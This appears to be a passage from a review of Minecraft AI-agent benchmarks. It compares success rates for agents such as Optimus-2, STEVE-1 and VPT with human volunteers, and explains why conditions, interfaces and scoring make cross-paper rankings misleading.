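Wood and stone tasks were nearly solved by 2023, and most of the later progress came on iron and redstone. For gold and diamond, the relative gains look larger than the absolute ones. Li and colleagues report that Optimus-1 improved on JARVIS-1 by 29% in the diamond group, a gain of 2.6 percentage points.

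The older agents, DEPS and JARVIS-1, had the advantage of starting with tools, while Optimus-1 started with nothing. The diamond figure in the DEPS column is the same as DEPS's rate for a single task, mining a diamond, in a separate comparison that Li and colleagues made on DEPS's own benchmark. The armour figure equals the average of four rates from that comparison. At least part of the column may therefore come from earlier results on fewer tasks, and some of the zeros could stand for tasks that DEPS never attempted.

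The volunteers' biggest lead was on iron. Dividing each later success rate by the iron rate gives a rough idea of how often a player who can get iron succeeds at the later task. The result is 20% for the volunteers and 17% for Optimus-2 on gold, 20% and 25% on diamond, and 39% and 53% on redstone. By this measure, Optimus-2 did about as well as the volunteers on gold and diamond, and better on redstone.

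The division isn't quite fair, because agents had ten minutes to make an iron item and thirty for items in the later groups. With thirty minutes, a slow agent might get iron much more often, and its true success rate for the stages after iron would then be lower than the calculated one. The shield provides a partial check, because it takes only one iron ingot and some planks but belongs to the armour group, which has the thirty-minute limit. Li and colleagues report that Optimus-2 made the shield in 45% of attempts, no better than its 53% on iron items in a third of the time. More time alone doesn't seem to help this agent much, so many of its failures probably come from getting stuck or dying.

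### How good a ceiling the volunteers provide

The volunteers scored 17% on gold and diamond with the same time limits and the same artificially common diamonds as the agents, so these tasks are hard for people too. An agent that scores 13% on diamond is much closer to the volunteers' score than to 100%. Some of the failures must come from bad luck, such as starting with no gold nearby.

The 30-minute limit seems to explain less of it. The volunteers' successful gold attempts averaged 13,142 game steps, or 11 minutes, and their successful diamond attempts averaged 13.5 minutes. If players reached iron after five minutes and then searched until the limit, with an equal chance of finding gold in each minute, the successes would average about 17 minutes. The actual gold successes came earlier, as if most players either found gold soon or stopped looking.

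Li and colleagues report that each volunteer attempted every task ten times and received $25. If every failed attempt in the gold, diamond, redstone and armour groups had lasted the full thirty minutes, each volunteer would have spent about 120 hours on those failures alone. Most of the failed attempts must therefore have ended sooner, because the player died or gave up.

The armour results are also surprisingly low. Five of the 13 items in that group are iron armour or the shield. The volunteers averaged 28.5% across the group, so their success rate on those five would be only 74% even if they had failed every attempt at the other eight. They reached 86% on ordinary iron items with a third of the playing time. Armour takes more iron, between four and eight ingots per piece, but the volunteers had time to find it.

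The human column therefore shows how ten volunteers performed for a small reward. More persistent or more skilled players could well score higher, so an agent that matched these volunteers would not have reached the best performance the game allows.

### Planning and control

The Optimus-2 experiments vary the planner and the controller separately, pairing each of two planners with each of two controllers. The planners are GPT-4V alone and GPT-4V with Optimus-1's stored recipes and past cases. The controllers are STEVE-1, which Optimus-1 uses, and GOAP, which Optimus-2 introduces.

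| Planner | Controller | Stone | Iron | Redstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | STEVE-1 | 20.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4V alone | GOAP | 31% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4V with recipes and past cases | STEVE-1 | 92.4% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4V with recipes and past cases | GOAP | 93% | 53% | 28% |

Adding recipes and past cases to the planner raised the success rate on iron items by 47 percentage points with the STEVE-1 controller and 41 with GOAP. Replacing STEVE-1 with GOAP, the better controller, added 12 points with the plain planner and about 6 with the full one. So most of the gain came from better planning, and much less from improving the agent's movements.

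Yet Li and colleagues argue that the controller is now the bottleneck. This is compatible with the table, because the component that produced the largest gain need not be the one that limits the agent afterwards. Optimus-2 is given the recipes, which are most of what it needs for a correct plan, and it still fails at nearly half the iron tasks. Better planning can't help much if the plan is already right and the agent can't find ore.

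A second experiment gave the controller a larger role. Li and colleagues supplied a recipe graph to two planners, GPT-4V and GLM-4V, and had them write their sub-goals in free language, such as "I have to find a tree to get 7 logs". For a rail, which takes iron, the success rates were:

| Planner | STEVE-1 | GOAP |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V | 0% | 39% |
| GPT-4V | 10% | 47% |

Here, changing the controller made a difference of nearly 40 points, while changing the planner made a difference of no more than ten. STEVE-1 also failed every attempt to make a golden shovel, a diamond pickaxe or a compass, while GOAP, using GPT-4V's plans, made them in 13%, 16% and 17% of attempts, respectively.

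STEVE-1 can make a rail, and did so in 42% of attempts as part of Optimus-1. Li and colleagues attribute its failures in the second experiment to poor understanding of free-form language, though other parts of the set-up may also have differed. GOAP, which contains a language model, copes better with unusual wording.

The two experiments had opposite results because the weakest part of the agent was different in each. GPT-4V on its own lacked recipes, so adding them helped most. When both planners had recipes but their plans were loosely worded, the controller's ability to interpret those plans mattered more. The share of failures caused by planning therefore isn't fixed, and a researcher who tests only one pairing of planner and controller can easily credit the wrong part.

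### Combined tasks in MCU

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents without planners in MCU, so their results show how far a controller alone gets on compositional tasks. Each agent attempted 30 atomic tasks and five compositional ones, with 30 different seeds per task. The compositional tasks included mining a diamond from scratch, dyeing and shearing a sheep, and tilling soil to plant seeds. GPT-4o scored videos of the attempts for task progress.

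Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents make less progress on compositional tasks. Their published averages support this, but for three of the four agents, the compositional average is too low to be consistent with the five individual scores.

| Agent | Average of the 30 atomic scores | Average of the five compositional scores | Compositional average as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
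| STEVE-1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| VPT, imitation only | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VPT, trained for diamonds | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With the corrected averages, compositional tasks are still harder for three agents, but by a smaller margin. The version of VPT trained to get diamonds shows no drop. It scored 0.90 on crafting a table from scratch and 0.50 on mining a diamond from scratch, both part of the sequence it had practised, and zero on the sheep and seed tasks. With only five tasks, the average depends largely on which tasks were chosen.

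These scores also differ greatly from success rates. GROOT, which takes its instructions from a sample video, scored 0.71 on mining a diamond from scratch, but that score includes partial credit for earlier stages. Optimus-2, which has a planner and a ready-made craft command, mined a diamond in only 11% of attempts.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a larger test with 90 atomic and 60 compositional tasks. They left GROOT out because recording a sample video for every task would have taken too many resources. The other three agents all struggled, and STEVE-1 did worse on the compositional tasks than on the atomic ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its training on short instructions left it unprepared for long ones.

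However, this test can't show how much harder it is to combine tasks, because the atomic and compositional tasks also differed in other ways. The atomic tasks used the hard setting, with complications such as bad weather and distracting objects, while the compositional ones used the simple setting. That should have made the compositional tasks easier, so combining tasks could have hurt STEVE-1 more than its decline suggests. Some of the compositional tasks also join their parts with "or", so an agent needs to complete only one part.

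### When crafting is the hard step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, compared ways for a model to express its actions, using more than 800 short tasks that people had designed and checked. They trained several versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, each with a different output format. In the first four rows of the table, a second, smaller network turned that output into key presses and mouse movements, while in the fifth the model wrote them itself. The OpenHA agent learned from a mixture of three of these formats.

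| What the model outputs | Example | Tasks in the open world | Tasks in menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action and a point in the image | Mine the oak log at this spot | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| A movement | Go forward, turn left | 27.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| A learned code | A token with no meaning in words | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| A named skill | Chop down trees | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Keys and mouse movements | Hold W and move the mouse left | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
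| A mixture (OpenHA) | | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |

No format was best at everything. Pointing at a target worked well in the open world and in combat, but rarely in menus. Movements such as "turn left" failed completely in menus because they can't indicate which square to click. The smaller networks also differed between formats, so a low score may reflect a weak network as well as a poor format.

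The evidence for training on a mixture is less clear because the published tables disagree. The version that names a target and then writes its own key presses has a combat success rate of 27.4% in one table and 14.8% in another. The mixed model beats it by about two percentage points using the first figure and about fifteen using the second.

The low scores in menus show how much work the "craft" command saves an agent. Eight of the eleven tasks for an iron sword involve crafting or smelting. An agent that had one independent try at each, with a 32.5% chance of success, would complete all eight about once in 8,000 attempts, even if it never had trouble finding materials. Crafting would then be the main obstacle, whereas for Optimus-2, which has the craft command, the main obstacle is getting the ore.

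This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since agents can retry and the OpenHA menu tasks include many items besides the simple ones in a sword chain. Training also makes a great difference. VPT usually completed all the crafting for an iron pickaxe with a mouse and keyboard, after intensive training on the few recipes involved. On Wang and colleagues' menu tasks, its success rate was 0.8%, because it could not be told which item to make.

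HiSTEVE combines written instructions, a planner and native controls. Tang and colleagues report that it can make an iron pickaxe from scratch with mouse and keyboard. In their LongBench tests, it succeeded in 42.9% of attempts at ordinary gathering and crafting tasks. This is lower than Optimus-2's 53% on iron items, but HiSTEVE has to do all its crafting by hand, so its result may well be the greater achievement.

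### Why a single ranking would mislead

The same goal has very different success rates in different papers. For a diamond, the published figures include:

| Agent | Success rate | Conditions that affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry in the 2021 MineRL competition | 21% | 15 minutes, 20 hand-designed actions |
| VPT, 2022 | Almost 20% | 10 minutes, mouse and keyboard, training for this goal |
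| DEPS, 2023 | 0.6% | Tools at the start, actions through code |
| MP5, 2023 | 30.0% | Crafting through a single control signal |
| Optimus-1, 2024 | 9.1% | 30 minutes, empty inventory, craft command, night vision, more diamonds |

Ranking these agents by success rate would hide the progress that researchers made on general agents. MP5 would come first and the 2021 entry second. Optimus-1 would rank well below the 2021 entry, which is three years older, despite having easier diamonds and twice as long to play. But Optimus-1 attempted 66 other tasks with the same planner and controller, while the 2021 entry was built for a single task.

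Human success rates also vary between tests. Players in Baker and colleagues' experiment made an iron pickaxe within ten minutes 57% of the time, while Li and colleagues' volunteers completed 86% of iron tasks in the same time. Baker's players were working towards a diamond pickaxe, while Li's volunteers had only the iron item to make. Li and colleagues had also brightened the dark scenes. If a change of conditions can shift human success rates by nearly 30 points, a gap of that size between two agents from different papers is weak evidence that one is better.

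The same agents can rank in opposite order on two benchmarks. JARVIS-VLA is a single network that turns images and instructions directly into mouse and keyboard actions. On the OpenHA tasks, its success rates were 30.0% in the open world, 25.1% in menus and 18.5% in combat, compared with 8.0%, 3.2% and 3.9% for STEVE-1. On MCU-Turbo, a set of 100 tasks from MCU, STEVE-1 had the highest average progress score of four agents, at 31.4%, and JARVIS-VLA had the lowest, at 25.6%.

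Both benchmarks come from the same research group and use the same version of Minecraft and the same kind of controls, but their tasks and scoring differ. MCU-Turbo gives partial credit from a video, while OpenHA counts only complete successes, which could favour an agent that finishes a smaller number of tasks cleanly.

STEVE-1's 8.0% is surprisingly low given its results elsewhere. It collected an average of 11 logs in two minutes in Li and colleagues' short tests, and it completed 98.6% of wood tasks with Optimus-1's planner. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the breadth of their benchmark, which includes tasks such as fishing that STEVE-1 had rarely encountered. Lack of time may also have contributed, as the tasks were very short, with every agent averaging under 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

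The number of attempts varies between studies, as do the test conditions. Wang and colleagues ran most tasks three times, Zheng and colleagues ran theirs 30 times in their main test, and Li and colleagues ran theirs between 30 and 67 times for Optimus-2. All LiveCraft results come from single runs.

Three runs per task are enough to estimate an average over hundreds of tasks, but not the success rate on any single task. The agent that points at its target averaged 37.1% in the open world, with a standard deviation of 38.5 points between tasks. If every task had the same 37.1% chance of success, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 28 points with three runs each. The larger spread means that the agent was much better at some tasks than at others, though three runs are too few to identify those tasks reliably. An agent with skills this uneven could do well on average and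 still fail almost every chain that includes one of its weak tasks.

### The newest models in these tests

Several of the best-measured agents rely on old language models. Optimus-1 and Optimus-2 plan with GPT-4V. Even HiSTEVE, from October 2026, plans with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its 25.0% success rate on long tasks therefore reflects a recent harness and controller but an old planner. It doesn't show how well the agent would do with a current planner, although the hand-written sub-goal templates would limit any gain.

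*MineExplorer* tested newer general-purpose models over hundreds of checked tasks. Its best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 12.3% of the tasks with four linked steps. Later models have appeared mainly in tests with one run each. Claude Opus 5.5 played Minecraft in LiveCraft and joined GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in ASIWorld, a survival game for AI agents.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first in ASIWorld, but the next two models were less than three points behind, and a second run could have changed the order.

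The interface also affects how well these models do. All four systems in LiveCraft did much better on survival tasks once they had tools for local actions, so some of the apparent failure to handle long tasks is trouble with the controls. None of these results is an upper limit for later models, and the maker of the model that scored 12.3% has since replaced it.

### What a game score predicts

Tests of whether good scores carry over from one set of tasks to another have mostly been limited to Minecraft, and the scores often carry over poorly. HiSTEVE succeeded at 85.0% of the short tasks in MineStudio Bench but only 37.4% of those in OpenHA. Its lead over the strongest rival was 20.0 percentage points on MineStudio Bench and 0.6 on OpenHA.

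Agents can make less progress in a harder setting even when the goal stays the same. When Zheng and colleagues moved six atomic tasks from simple to hard settings, GROOT's average progress fell from 0.50 to 0.36. On MCU-Turbo, the four agents' progress scores were 18% to 26% lower in the hard setting.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much variety an agent needs in training before its results hold in new situations. They trained agents to hunt sheep from between 100 and ten million starting states, which varied in terrain, equipment and the number and distance of the sheep, and tested each agent on the full range. Agents trained on few states did well on those and badly on the rest. The gap closed only at about ten million states, and even those agents never learned to look behind them for a sheep.

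Hunting a sheep is one atomic task in one game. If an agent needs that much variety to do it reliably, its success rate on a fixed set of worlds is a poor predictor of how well it will do in other worlds, and an even poorer predictor of how well it will do other kinds of work.

To find out whether a Minecraft score predicts reliability at long tasks such as software repair, researchers would have to test many agents on both and see whether the same ones did well. *StructAgent* runs one design in both Minecraft and office software, which shows that the design works in more than one setting but not that a score in one predicts a score in the other. Li and colleagues tested Optimus-2 only in Minecraft and left other simulators to future work. Optimus-2's 53% success rate on iron items estimates how often it makes them in new random worlds, given a craft command and ten minutes to play.
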